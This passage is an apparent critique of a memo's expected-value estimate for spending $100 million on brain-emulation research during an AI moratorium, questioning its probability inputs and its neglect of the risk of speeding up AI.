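| 1 year | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 3 years | 2.8% | 0.6% |
| 10 years | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The chance is highest when the moratorium's average life equals the time needed to build an emulation, and even then it is below 1%. Since the timing would probably be less convenient, the memo uses 0.3%. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, a 10% chance that the world would agree to a moratorium in that case, and a reduction in the risk of extinction of ten percentage points if emulations arrived in time. Multiplying everything together gives

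0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003.

So $100 million would lower the risk by three in a million. Smaller sums would do more good per dollar, because the first $10 million would save half as much time as the full $100 million.

Several of these inputs are little more than guesses. The nine days come from multiplying the time that all emulation research before general AI might save (two weeks to three months) by the share of that research that $100 million would pay for. No evidence supports that range, and the two 10% probabilities are just as uncertain. A constant chance of collapse is also a doubtful assumption, because a treaty might be most fragile in its first months or when it came up for renewal.

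The twelve months come from a schedule in which superintelligent AI removes every obstacle that isn't physical, but a moratorium would presumably prevent anyone from building that AI. With weaker AI, emulation would take longer and more of the earlier work would still be useful. At the most favourable rate of collapse, *V* equals Δ ÷ (e*T*), so it depends on the share of the remaining time that the money saves. In the memo's figures that share is 2.5%. If it were 10%, *V* would be about 3.7%.

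Someone who accepted that figure, put the chance that emulations would be useful at 50%, and put the chance of a moratorium at 30% would estimate a benefit of about 550 in a million. None of these changes is outlandish, yet together they make the estimate more than 180 times the memo's.

The calculation also leaves out the harm from speeding up AI, which the memo treats as negligible. By the memo's central estimate, spending $100 million on emulation would bring AI forward by 0.8 days. If having one year less to prepare raised the risk by one percentage point, 0.8 days would raise it by about 22 in a million. That increase is seven times the benefit the memo calculates, but a twenty-fifth of the benefit with the more generous inputs.
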